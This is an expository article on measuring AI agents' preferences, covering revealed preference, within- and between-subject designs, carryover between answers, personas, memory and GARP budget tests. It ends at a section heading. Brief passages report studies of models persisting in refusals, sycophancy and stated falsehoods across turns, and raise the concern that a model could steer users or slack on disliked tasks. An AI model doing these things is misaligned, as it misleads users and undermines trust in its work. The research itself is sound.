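# Measuring the preferences of AI agents: repeated choices from one agent or random assignment across many

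## Single choices, sets of choices and the two designs

Revealed preference is a method for inferring what an agent prefers from what it chooses. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938. Under his rule, an agent that picks x when it could have had y reveals a preference for x over y. Economists developed the method for human consumers. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, mostly large language models, which in ordinary use pick between tasks, recommend products and answer moral questions.

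*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. This definition does not address whether the model feels anything. Preferences matter in practice because a model that prefers some tasks may steer its users towards them or work less hard on the others.

To find such a disposition, a researcher can use a within-subject design, giving the same agent many menus of options and checking whether its choices are consistent. In a between-subject design, the researcher instead assigns each agent at random to a single menu or condition and compares the groups. Choosing between the designs is an old problem in research on human subjects, but it is different for language models because a researcher can copy the model, erase every trace of earlier questions and ask again.

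### Menus, orderings and rules of choice

A menu is the set of options on offer in one choice. It may be a short list, such as three tasks, or a budget set, which contains every bundle of goods the agent can afford at given prices and income. For example, with an income of 12 and two goods that cost 2 and 3, the agent can buy six units of the cheaper good, four of the more expensive one, or three of the cheaper and two of the more expensive. At prices p and income w, the budget set contains every bundle x with p·x ≤ w. One choice from a budget set compares a bundle with many others at once. The economist Andrews (2026) writes in *Revealed Rationality* that a researcher can generate such problems for a language model cheaply and in large numbers, which is hard to do with people. The consistency condition for budget choices is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP.

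A preference ordering ranks the options from best to worst. It must be complete, so for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive, so if the agent prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z. When the set of options is finite, an agent that meets both conditions behaves as if it assigned each option a number, called its utility, and always chose an option with the highest utility. An ordering is strict if it has no ties.

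Two kinds of rule connect orderings to menus. A choice function gives one chosen option for each menu, while a choice correspondence gives the set of all options the agent would accept as best. If the agent has a strict ordering, that set contains only the chosen option. If there are ties, the set can contain several options, but experiments nearly always record only one.

### Three options and one agent

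Suppose an agent faces the menu {x, y, z} once and picks x. Three options allow six strict orderings, and the pick rules out the four that do not have x on top, leaving x ≻ y ≻ z and x ≻ z ≻ y. A single pick cannot conflict with any other, so an agent that chose by rolling a die would look just as consistent.

Now let the same agent choose from each of the three pairs. Its answers can form eight patterns.

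| From {x, y} | From {y, z} | From {x, z} | Strict ordering that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | x | x, y, z |
| x | z | x | x, z, y |
| x | z | z | z, x, y |
| y | y | x | y, x, z |
| y | y | z | y, z, x |
| y | z | z | z, y, x |
| x | y | z | none: a cycle |
| y | z | x | none: a cycle |

The choices can now violate transitivity, but an agent that flips a coin for each pair still produces one of the six transitive patterns 75% of the time. The test's power, its chance of catching such an agent, is therefore only 25%.

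Repeating a set of choices helps distinguish circular preferences from chance. In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, the psychologist Birnbaum (2020) reanalyzed an experiment in which 100 people chose between pairs of gambles and later made the same choices again. For one trio of gambles, 26 of the 100 gave the same cycle on both occasions. Someone choosing at random would give that cycle twice with probability 1/64 (1/8 × 1/8), so chance would produce only one or two such people in a group of 100. Some of the 26 therefore seem to have had circular preferences. This evidence depends on having all six choices, three from each occasion, from the same person.

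### Three options and three agents

If each pair is instead given to a different agent, the answers can form a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) without any agent contradicting itself. The agent that chose x over y may rank the options x, y, z. The one that chose y over z may rank them y, z, x, and the one that chose z over x may rank them z, x, y.

The difficulty persists with larger numbers. If a population divides equally among those three orderings, two thirds of it prefers x to y, two thirds prefers y to z and two thirds prefers z to x. This is Condorcet's paradox in social choice theory. *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) calculates how often a cycle appears when one of the three orderings is drawn afresh for each pair, as happens when a new agent from this population answers each time. The chance is (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one third. Coin flips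 produce a cycle only a quarter of the time, so a population of perfectly consistent agents can look less consistent than a coin if cycles are the only measure.

A single agent can produce the same effect if its ordering changes from one occasion to the next. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a doctoral student who offered his adviser two meeting places at a time. Over many meetings, she chose the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two times in three. She taught in three different buildings and always picked the place closer to where she had taught that day. Her ordering was transitive on each day, but her majority choices across all the meetings formed a cycle.

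Regenwetter and colleagues therefore separate variability, where an agent wants different things at different times, from structural inconsistency, where no ordering fits its preferences even at one moment. Variability cannot explain every pattern of choices. Another student's adviser chose the first place over the second 90% of the time and the second over the third 90% of the time, but the first over the third only 70% of the time. Both 90% preferences must hold together on at least 80% of occasions, and on each of those a transitive chooser also prefers the first place to the third, so no mixture of orderings can produce all three rates. In general, any mixture of orderings must satisfy P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1, where P(x,y) is the probability of choosing x over y.

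### What a single pick leaves out

The example has so far assumed strict orderings. Suppose instead that the agent is indifferent between x and y and prefers both to z. It picks x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}. These picks are contradictory if they are treated as a choice function, because adding z should not turn a preference for x into a preference for y. They are consistent with a choice correspondence in which the acceptable set is {x, y} for both menus and the agent happened to pick a different member each time.

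On any one occasion, an observer sees the one option an agent chooses, never the whole set of options it would be willing to choose. Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021) make this point in *Inferential Choice Theory* as a criticism of economics textbooks, which start from choice correspondences (rules that assign such a set to each menu) on the ground that choices, unlike preferences, are observable. Repeated choices from the same menu can help to recover the set, given some rule for telling a tie between options from an occasional mistake.

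*Identifying Choice Correspondences* (Bouacida, 2021) gives an example of how the omission can lead to a bad decision. A pizza-maker on a small island wants to cut his range to one pizza. Half the islanders like the vegetarian and the four-cheese equally and rank the ham last. The other half like the ham and the four-cheese equally and rank the vegetarian last. Four-cheese therefore suits everybody. But if enough islanders happen to buy their other favourite, the vegetarian or the ham sells best, and the pizza-maker drops the four-cheese.

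Bouacida studied how common such ties are by letting people choose between four paid tasks and name more than one. In over half of the recorded choices, people named at least two tasks, although he had picked the tasks because earlier work suggested people had firm views about them. Some of those choices carried a one-cent bonus that rewarded longer lists, but even without a bonus, only 15% of the subjects always named a single task. These results don't show that language models have ties as often, but they do mean that a forced pick is weak evidence of a strict preference.

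### Averages and individuals

In *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, the economist List (2025) uses an example from the sports card market to show what each design recovers. Buyers approach six dealers to test whether they quote women higher prices than men. In the between-subject version, each dealer meets one buyer. Three dealers quote men an average of $111.67 and the other three quote women an average of $113.33, so the estimated effect is $1.67. In the within-subject version, every dealer meets both a man and a woman, and the average effect is $10. Three dealers quote the woman $20 or $25 more, two quote both buyers the same price, and one quotes the woman $5 less.

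The gap between $1.67 and $10 is due to chance in a tiny sample. More dealers would shrink it but would not reveal who discriminates. Random assignment identifies the average outcome in each condition, and therefore the average effect. How much the effect varies between dealers also depends on how the two prices each dealer would quote correlate across dealers, which nobody can observe when each dealer quotes only one. The same limit applies to the three agents above, because each answered only one pair and we can't see how one agent's answers to different pairs are related.

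A within-subject design yields richer data but requires extra assumptions. Every subject must stay to the end, the outcome must not drift with time, and an earlier condition must not affect a later answer. List regards this last problem, known as carryover, as typically the hardest to rule out. He cites an experiment by Uri Gneezy in which people judged a car salesman's lie that cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of the people who saw only the $250 lie, 36% called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who saw both, apparently because it looked milder next to the $1,000 lie.

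### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It starts from a context, which is all the preceding text, including its own earlier answers. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling step picks one, and the program adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. One execution from a starting context to an answer is called a run. A setting called temperature controls how closely the sampling follows the probabilities. Suppose a model gives x a 60% chance and y a 40% chance. At temperature 1, the sampling keeps those odds. At 0.5, it squares both numbers and rescales them, so x comes up about 69% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, x comes up every time. The temperature the researcher sets therefore affects how consistent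 the same model's choices appear.

Researchers can sometimes measure a model's choice probability without repeated sampling. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, labelled the options 1 and 2, and read off the probabilities of those two tokens. A single reading gave them the choice probability, which takes many trials to estimate with people. The method excludes models whose developers do not release token probabilities, and it captures the answer before any reasoning. A model that reasons first writes a different text on each run, so researchers still have to sample its answers repeatedly and count them.

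Answering a question does not change the model. Unless the surrounding software stores a memory, a run with a fresh context starts with no trace of earlier questions or answers. The researcher can ask about {x, y}, discard the run and ask about {y, z} from the same starting state, or do both at once on a thousand copies. Carryover cannot occur between such runs, but it is hard to exclude with human subjects, who cannot forget earlier questions on request.

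A model's choices may still vary in the way the adviser's do. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly gave seven models pairs of options. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Across the study, a mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted new choices better than one ordering with random error. Wasson and colleagues found less sign of mixtures. Of their 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ordering in the loose sense that the higher-ranked option in every pair had at least an even chance of being chosen, and only 13 fitted any mixture. The matter is open because the studies used different models and different tests. Chawla,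 Thompson and Young compared how well the two descriptions predict choices, while Wasson and colleagues tested whether the choice probabilities fit each description at all.

### Four meanings of "stable"

Defining a preference as a stable disposition requires saying what "stable" means. An agent that always takes the first option listed, an extreme case of position bias, has no preference among the options. Yet when asked to choose between x or y, y or z, and x or z, with the options listed in that order, it gives answers that fit the ordering x, y, z every time. If the last pair is listed as z or x instead, its answers form a cycle every time.

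That agent is stable on repetition, meaning that it makes the same choice when given the same prompt. This is the easiest kind of stability to achieve. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that nine models' most probable choices of flights, restaurants and consumer products settled quickly under repeated sampling.

Stability across menus is a stricter requirement, because choices from different menus must fit together. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models and report that cycles were rarer in the more capable ones. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also tests for another possible failure, in which the odds of choosing a over b change when the menu gains a third option that is worse than both.

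A preference should also survive a change of wording, label or order that leaves the options themselves unchanged. The agent that always picks the first option fails this test, and real models often do too. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards. Most hardly reacted to new labels at the study's anchor horizons, but at horizons of one to five years, several model families often switched their answer when the two options swapped places. In the moral choices that Wasson and colleagues collected, reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging over such differences can hide them. When the researchers pooled each model's answers, four of the five models showed a tidy ordering, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok,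 that ordering matched none of those from the separate sets.

The remaining sense is stability across tasks, which helps identify what the preference is for. Wang and colleagues had models choose between a shorter and a longer version of a job and then do the one they chose. The models usually preferred the shorter version more strongly when the job was alphabetical sorting or temperature conversion than when a job of similar length involved metaphors or crossword clues. This difference points to a dislike of tedious work, whereas a test with sorting alone might have led the researchers to report a dislike of long work.

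## Deciding what counts as one agent and what it remembers

It is usually obvious who made a choice in an experiment on people, but not in one on a language model, because one trained model can hold thousands of separate conversations at once, under different instructions. Researchers can therefore count the same set of answers as coming from one agent or from many.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss a philosophical version of this problem: which entity would a language model's beliefs and desires belong to, if it has any? The candidates they review include the model itself, the hardware that runs it, and the model as it takes part in one conversation. They add two based on the character, or persona, that a model adopts. Hardware is the easiest to set aside, because a service may send successive messages of one conversation to machines in different states, and one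 machine may serve many conversations at once.

A researcher running an experiment on choices can define the subject as whatever they hold fixed across all the choices in a comparison, without having to settle where a mind is. Any preference they find belongs only to that subject.

### Five possible subjects

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns a context into probabilities. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's first message, usually to give instructions. A persona may come from the system prompt, the user or further training. Some deployed agents also have a memory, a store of notes or past conversations that the surrounding software adds to later contexts.

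| Subject | What stays fixed | Within-subject design |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The trained model | Many menus in fresh contexts, under a range of instructions |
| Weights plus system prompt | The model and its instructions | Many menus in fresh contexts that all open with the same system prompt |
| A persona | The model and the character it plays | Many menus in fresh contexts that all set up the same character |
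| One conversation | The model and one growing text | Many menus in a single unbroken conversation |
| An agent with lasting memory | The model, its instructions and its stored memory | Many menus to the same agent, or to copies restored from one saved state |

When a researcher gives one model 50 menus, each in a fresh context, the design is within-subject if the weights count as the agent. The same weights made all 50 choices, so the researcher can check whether the choices are consistent with each other. If each conversation counts as a separate agent, the design is between-subject, because each agent made only one choice and its consistency can't be tested. A cycle in the 50 choices would show that the weights do not follow one fixed ordering across runs, but each conversation may still have had a consistent ordering of its own, like the voters in Condorcet's paradox.

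Claims about the weights alone are the hardest to support, because a model never answers without some context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. They posed each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The pattern of choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 tests that compared two of these settings. It differed in 15 of 60 tests for Llama-3.1-8B, the least sensitive model, and in 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive.

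When asked the bare question, all five models placed countries of the Global North higher than they did on average across the settings. A fresh context with no instructions is therefore one more context, not a neutral midpoint, and a researcher who uses only that one has studied the weights plus an empty prompt. When Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare 50 outcomes, the broad order across categories stayed the same when the setting changed, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47.

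Personas can differ even more. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) estimated utilities from choices between pairs of tasks, first with no persona prompt and then under several personas. The utilities of an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default assistant, so pooling their choices would not describe either one accurately. The personas still share some of the model's internal workings. Pushing the model's internal activity along a direction that tracked the assistant's preferences also controlled the other personas' choices.

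A fixed system prompt does not guarantee a fixed persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe a conversation in which repeated questions about a model's own experience gradually moved it away from its assistant persona, until it claimed to be conscious. A researcher studying a persona should set it up again for each menu or check that it has lasted. Some budget experiments fix a role for each batch of questions, which makes the role part of the subject. The weights may also change without notice, because some services switch between a standard model and a reasoning model within a conversation. To keep the weights fixed, the researcher has to request a specific version and record it.

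A human subject has tastes before an experiment begins, and the questions reveal them. By contrast, two conversations with the same model weights and the same text so far do not differ in anything that could affect the next answer. If one later favours x and the other y, the difference must have entered through the text, perhaps through the random sampling of an early answer. A model may contain several preference orderings, as Chawla, Thompson and Young's results suggest, but only the text can keep a conversation consistent with one of them. Testing a conversation for consistency therefore partly tests how the model responds to its own earlier answers.

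### How one answer affects the next

When a second menu follows in the same conversation, the context already contains the model's first answer. The model computes the probabilities for its second answer using internal values stored for every earlier token, including those in its first answer, so the probabilities may differ from those in a fresh context. The third answer can likewise depend on the first two. Because sampling is partly random, an accidental first pick can influence every later answer.

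Beckmann and Butlin tested whether these stored values matter. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to claim consciousness, left the words unchanged, and edited the stored values for the model's own past turns. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a language model all ten times after it. The experiment was small, used only one model, and concerned identity rather than choice.

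*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured the effect of a single earlier answer in 22 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Armstrong chose 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and lawyers, and wrote six yes-or-no questions for each type of subject. Pairing the questions in both orders gave 3,600 pairs. For each pair, he put the first question in the conversation with an answer already filled in as the model's own, "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. He then asked the second question and recorded the probabilities for the model's answer. The two versions differed by one token, so any difference in the second answer came from that token.

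Armstrong measured the shift in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If ℓ is the log-odds of "Yes" to the second question, the shift is

κ = ℓ(after "Yes") − ℓ(after "No").

A positive κ means that the first answer shifts the second in the same direction. Changing the first answer moved the chance of a second "Yes" by 9 percentage points in the median model, and by 6 to 22 points in all models except one very small one, where it moved by 71. The table gives some of Armstrong's results. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow instructions.

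| Model | Average change in the chance of "Yes" (points) | Pairs in which the second answer moved the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 22 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 | 36% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 15 | 93% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 9 | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 7 | 74% |
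| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 | 12% |

The last three rows share one base model, so the differences between them come from later training. Armstrong could compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version in three families, and in all three the tuned version had fewer pairs that moved the same way.

Carryover can also depend on the system prompt. The figures in the table come from a prompt that told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. When Armstrong instead told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that it was a helpful assistant, the share of pairs that moved the same way rose from 12% to 81%. He compared the two prompts in five other models and found no such reversal in the parts of the network that carry the effect. A researcher therefore cannot measure carryover in one model and apply the correction to another, or even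 to the same model under new instructions.

Earlier context changes a model's choice probabilities most when the options are nearly tied. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 99% to only 99.6%. In about two thirds of the pairs that Armstrong tested on instruction-tuned models, the model's second answer had a probability of at least 99% when he asked the question alone. The average change in probability therefore probably understates the effect on menus where the options are nearly tied.

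These experiments used yes-or-no judgments with inserted first answers. They show that one answer can change the next, but not how large the effect is when a model picks between tasks or bundles of goods. Armstrong also removed most of the effect by deleting one direction from the model's internal activity, but this changed some models' answers to questions asked alone, so a fresh context is the safer remedy.

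### Consistent answers without a preference

Carryover can make an agent with no preferences look consistent. If an agent is indifferent between x, y and z and sees each pair in a fresh context, it chooses at random, and a quarter of its sets of three answers form a cycle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Suppose it is instead asked about {x, y}, {y, z} and {x, z}, in that order, in one conversation. If it repeats its earlier pick 90% of the time when a menu contains exactly one option it has picked before, and otherwise chooses at random, only 3% of its sets of answers form a cycle.

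If the agent picks x from the first menu, a cycle requires it to pick y from the second (a chance of one half) and then z from the third (one tenth), so the probability of a cycle is 5%. If it picks y first, a cycle requires z and then x (one tenth each), so the probability is 1%. The two first picks are equally likely, so only 3% of conversations contain a cycle. The agent looks strongly transitive, even though it picks x from the first menu in only half of conversations.

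The opposite can happen to an agent with firm preferences. Suppose an agent ranks x above y above z and follows this ranking in every fresh context. Within a conversation, however, it likes variety, and 40% of the time it passes over an option it has already picked for one it hasn't. It picks x from {x, y}, then y from {y, z}, and in 40% of conversations it then picks z from {x, z}. The choices in those conversations form a cycle, although the agent's preferences are not circular.

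Armstrong's figures do not show which of these patterns a model will produce. A model that answers "Yes" when asked whether chess is a sport might reasonably be less likely to answer "Yes" if next asked whether chess is mainly a hobby. Opposite answers can therefore be the coherent ones.

A model's consistency on a personality test can come from the conversation. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, a 120-item questionnaire. They asked each item in a fresh context, then repeated the test in a single session that kept all earlier answers. They also listed the response options in three orders. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer under all three orders on 45% of the items in fresh contexts and on 91% in a single session.

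The personality scores changed between the two settings, most of all in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, so the second figure alone does not show that the model had a stable personality. The session made the answers agree with one another, but not with the answers from fresh contexts. Nor did a session always increase agreement. When Sandhan and colleagues reworded the instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's agreement was 53% in fresh contexts and 33% in a session.

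They also planted false answers in the history. The models had described a statement as "neither accurate nor inaccurate" only two or three times in 120. When the history showed that option as the model's answer to every earlier item, the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it every time. Those last two models' uniform answers came from the planted history.

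### Longer histories, question order and batches

Carryover also appears over longer conversations, although it is easy to overestimate there. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) studied three behaviours: refusing a request, agreeing too readily with the user, and stating falsehoods. The study recorded whether the behaviour was present at each turn, then estimated the probability that it stays present and the probability that it stays absent. If the previous turn makes no difference, the two add up to 1. The sum averaged 1.31 in three open-weight models and was highest for refusal, at almost 1.6. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the study did not test on refusal, it ranged from 0.99 to 1.40.

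Part of this persistence may arise because Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and such questions tend to get similar answers even in separate conversations. When they held the question fixed in a further test on one model and varied what came before it, the sums ranged from 1.03 to 1.20, which still indicates carryover but less of it. Shuffling the topics also weakened the persistence in the main experiment. The researchers attribute this to the loss of a coherent context, but it would also happen if similar neighbouring questions had caused some of the persistence. This is a reason to randomise the order of the menus in a preference experiment, so that similar menus do not always follow one another.

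Order effects have a long history in opinion polls. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) begins with a 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. The share who said Clinton was honest was 50% when his name came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, it was 68% when his name came first and 60% when it came second. Yet the share of people who gave different answers about the two men was almost the same in both orders, 22.1% and 22.5%. The QQ ("quantum question") equality, which comes from a model based on quantum probability, holds when this share is the same in both orders.

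Kang proved that plain copying can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent says yes to question A 80% of the time and to question B 40% of the time when each is asked alone. When a question comes second, the agent repeats its previous answer a quarter of the time and otherwise answers as if that question were asked alone. It then says yes to B 50% of the time after A, and yes to A 70% of the time after B. Its two answers differ 42% of the time in either order, so the equality holds. Both questions show an order effect, although the agent never reconsidered either one.

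Kang then tried the check on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that reversed direction in Armstrong's study. Of 18 pairs of questions, 13 broke the equality by more than the allowed margin of 0.02. In one pair, the two answers differed at least 98% of the time in one order and at most 2% in the other. The cause is hard to identify because in 17 of the pairs most of the model's answers had probabilities above 99%, which leaves little to compare. Thirteen of the 18 pairs used the labels A and B, and swapping the labels changed the verdict for four of them. Kang concludes that researchers should check for near-certain answers and swap labels before interpreting an order effect.

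Putting many questions into one prompt saves money but creates the same dependence. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models predict how real people answered social surveys. Grouping related questions cut the number of prompt tokens per question by 58% on average and raised accuracy in 46 of 48 comparisons. The grouping was partly meant to let later predictions draw on earlier ones, since a person's views on related matters tend to go together. But the grouped questions also shared a larger set of the person's known answers, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from earlier predictions. This dependence is useful for predicting people, but a researcher measuring a model's own choices should analyse a batch of menus as one conversation.

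### Measuring carryover

To find out how much earlier answers matter, a researcher can give the model the same menus both in fresh contexts and together in one conversation, in random order, and compare the answers. Suppose there are 12 menus, each offering a coding task and an editing task. The researcher runs each menu 100 times, each time in a fresh context, and also holds 1,200 conversations that each contain all 12 menus in a new random order, so each menu comes first in about 100 of them.

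The results for one menu might look like this:

| Setting | Runs | Picks of the coding task | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| First in a conversation | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Later in a conversation | 1,100 | 858 | 78% |

The first two rows should agree apart from chance, because the model has no earlier answers in either case. If they don't, something else differs, such as an instruction that announces a series of questions. Here they do agree, and the model picks the coding task 61% of the time across the two rows combined. Later in a conversation, it picks that task 17 percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 24 points. The model's preference for the coding task in this menu is therefore mild in fresh contexts, though it would have looked strong from the conversation data alone.

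Suppose the model picks the coding task 86% of the time right after picking another coding task, and 60% of the time after picking an editing task. The 26-point gap is not a reliable estimate of the previous pick's effect, because the model is more likely to pick an editing task when the menu offers an attractive one, and that menu may itself affect the next choice. Armstrong's method avoids this problem by keeping the previous menu the same, inserting each answer in turn and comparing the model's next choices.

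For models that release token probabilities, Kang's procedure calculates the chance of each combination of answers without sampling. It inserts each possible first answer, reads the probabilities for the second question, and weights them by the probability of that first answer. This is practical only for short sequences, since three menus with two options each need seven readings per order and 12 such menus need 4,095.

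The comparison should also cover consistency. The researcher can build many artificial sets of 12 answers with no carryover by drawing one fresh-context answer at random for each menu, then score their consistency and compare them with the real conversations. If the model picks the coding task 61% of the time from every menu, for example, only about 0.3% of the artificial sets will consist of 12 coding picks. If 15% of the real conversations do, the earlier answers have created most of that uniformity. The report should give both scores, since the fresh-context score describes the weights under that prompt and the conversation score describes conversations.

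In both settings, the researcher should randomise which option comes first and which label it carries, because a model may keep choosing the label "A" rather than the coding task it prefers. The researcher should also keep their own messages between menus neutral. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models moved towards a user's stated views and reversed correct answers when the user challenged them.

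Generating many answers together on the same hardware can also distort them. Kang found this problem on one version of the software, and it did not occur when he generated answers one at a time. No verdict changed when he repeated his own checks that way, but a small rerun like this takes little compute and could catch distortion that does affect the results.

### When the agent should keep its memory

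Fresh contexts are the wrong choice if the question is about an agent that remembers. A company that deploys an assistant for months may want to know which suppliers it favours after hundreds of purchases. Clearing its memory before every menu would replace that assistant with a new one each time. Sandhan and colleagues make a similar argument about personality tests, because real conversations have a history. When models played fictional characters, keeping their earlier answers brought their personality scores closer to human raters' scores for the characters. The average error fell only slightly, from 6.9 to 6.5 with one model and from 6.7 to 6.4 with another. Random answers had an average error of 8.2.

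*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) gives stronger evidence that memory belongs to the subject. It simulated a society of fifty agents with lasting memories. In a separate run, the researchers added an agent with an authoritarian persona. They then gave its memories to an ordinary agent that kept its own persona, and gave an ordinary agent's memories to the authoritarian one. In both cases, the agent's behaviour fell between that of the ordinary agents and the original authoritarian. When two agents swapped memories and the simulation restarted, the transplanted memories also governed their later behaviour. The effects of persona and memory are hard to separate fully, because each agent's persona had shaped the memories it wrote. The study also measured general behaviour rather than choices from menus. But two agents with the same weights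 and instructions can clearly act differently because of what they remember.

A researcher can keep an agent's memory and still prevent carryover between test menus by saving the agent's complete state, restoring a copy before each menu and discarding the copy afterwards. Every copy then has the same months of experience and no trace of the other test questions. This makes the comparison within-subject for the agent as it was when saved, which no experiment on people can achieve. To learn how the agent's choices develop, the researcher should instead let it continue from one menu to the next, and can give several copies the menus in different orders to see how much the order matters.

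The copies must include everything the agent draws on, such as stored notes, the current conversation and any files it can read. Even then, the agent may not use all of it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested whether agents apply what they remember about a user's preferences. In one example, an agent stored a user's peanut allergy but later ignored it when recommending a Thai dish. The best systems acted on no more than two thirds of the preferences they remembered. An agent's own choices could similarly vary if its software retrieves different notes for different menus, so the researcher should record which notes entered the context each time.

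## Building budget sets and testing the choices for consistency

A language model can answer each question in a fresh context, so a researcher can give it dozens of budget sets with no carryover between them, then test whether any utility function could explain all its choices. The researcher first chooses the goods, draws the budgets, fixes the model's role and collects its choices. The researcher then works out which preferences the choices reveal, checks them for contradictions and measures how large any contradictions are.

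### Goods, budgets and answers

The goods must be things the agent can trade off and wants more of. Andrews suggests groceries, retirement investments and time divided between tasks. The standard test assumes that, for any bundle, the agent would prefer some slightly different one, so it does not suit an agent that would rather leave part of its budget unspent.

The budgets must cross, because if one lies entirely inside another, the bundle picked from the larger one always lies outside the smaller one, and the two choices cannot conflict. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) gave each of 168 undergraduates 50 budgets over three goods. A computer drew the budgets at random, but spending a whole budget on any one good always bought between 10 and 100 units, and for at least one of the goods it bought 50 or more.

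Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role for each batch of questions. He cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert personas, such as a biotechnology expert, made a model's budget choices much less consistent.

Collecting the answers can be difficult because the model has to name a bundle within its budget. Seror (2024) found in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* that models often got the arithmetic wrong, so he gave them lists of options within the budget instead. Another solution is to ask the model to divide a fixed number of points between the goods, so its answers only have to add up to the total.

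### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Number the questions, and let pₜ be the prices in question t and xₜ the bundle the agent picked. The choice directly reveals a preference for xₜ over another chosen bundle xₛ if the agent could have afforded xₛ at the time:

pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ

If xₛ cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the agent could have bought xₛ and had money left for more. Preferences can also form chains. If the choices reveal a preference for x₁ over x₂ and for x₂ over x₃, they indirectly reveal one for x₁ over x₃. Write xₜ R xₛ when a direct preference or a chain leads from xₜ to xₛ. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) then requires that

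if xₜ R xₛ, then pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ.

GARP requires that if the choices reveal that xₜ is at least as good as xₛ, then xₜ must not have been cheaper than xₛ when the agent picked xₛ. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) gives an equivalent version, in which GARP fails whenever the choices contain a cycle of revealed preferences with at least one strict link. A cycle without a strict link is acceptable, because the agent may be indifferent between the bundles.

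The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is exactly the right condition. For any finite set of budget choices, his theorem says that these three statements are equivalent:

1. The choices satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0 such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of questions.
3. There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function for which every xₜ is a best affordable bundle.

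In the second statement, uₜ is the utility of the bundle picked in question t, and λₜ is the value of a little more income at that point. A computer can search for these numbers. If it finds them, the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all the questions gives the utility of any bundle x. Andrews stresses that the theorem works in both directions, so if a set of choices satisfies GARP, no other test of the same choices can show that the agent was not maximising some utility function.

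Suppose an agent has an income of 10. At prices (1, 2) it picks 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, and at prices (2, 1) it picks 4 and 2. The table gives the cost of each bundle at each set of prices.

| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10, picked | 8 |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10, picked |

The first choice reveals a strict preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2), and the second reveals the opposite, so the two choices violate GARP. Both times, the agent bought more of the more expensive good. If two agents with different tastes had each made one of these choices, neither would have been inconsistent.

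If the agent had picked (4, 3) and then (3, 4), each bundle would have cost 11 at the other budget's prices, so GARP would hold. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 then satisfies Afriat's inequalities. The resulting utility of a bundle (a, b) is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, minus 10.

### Measuring the size of a violation

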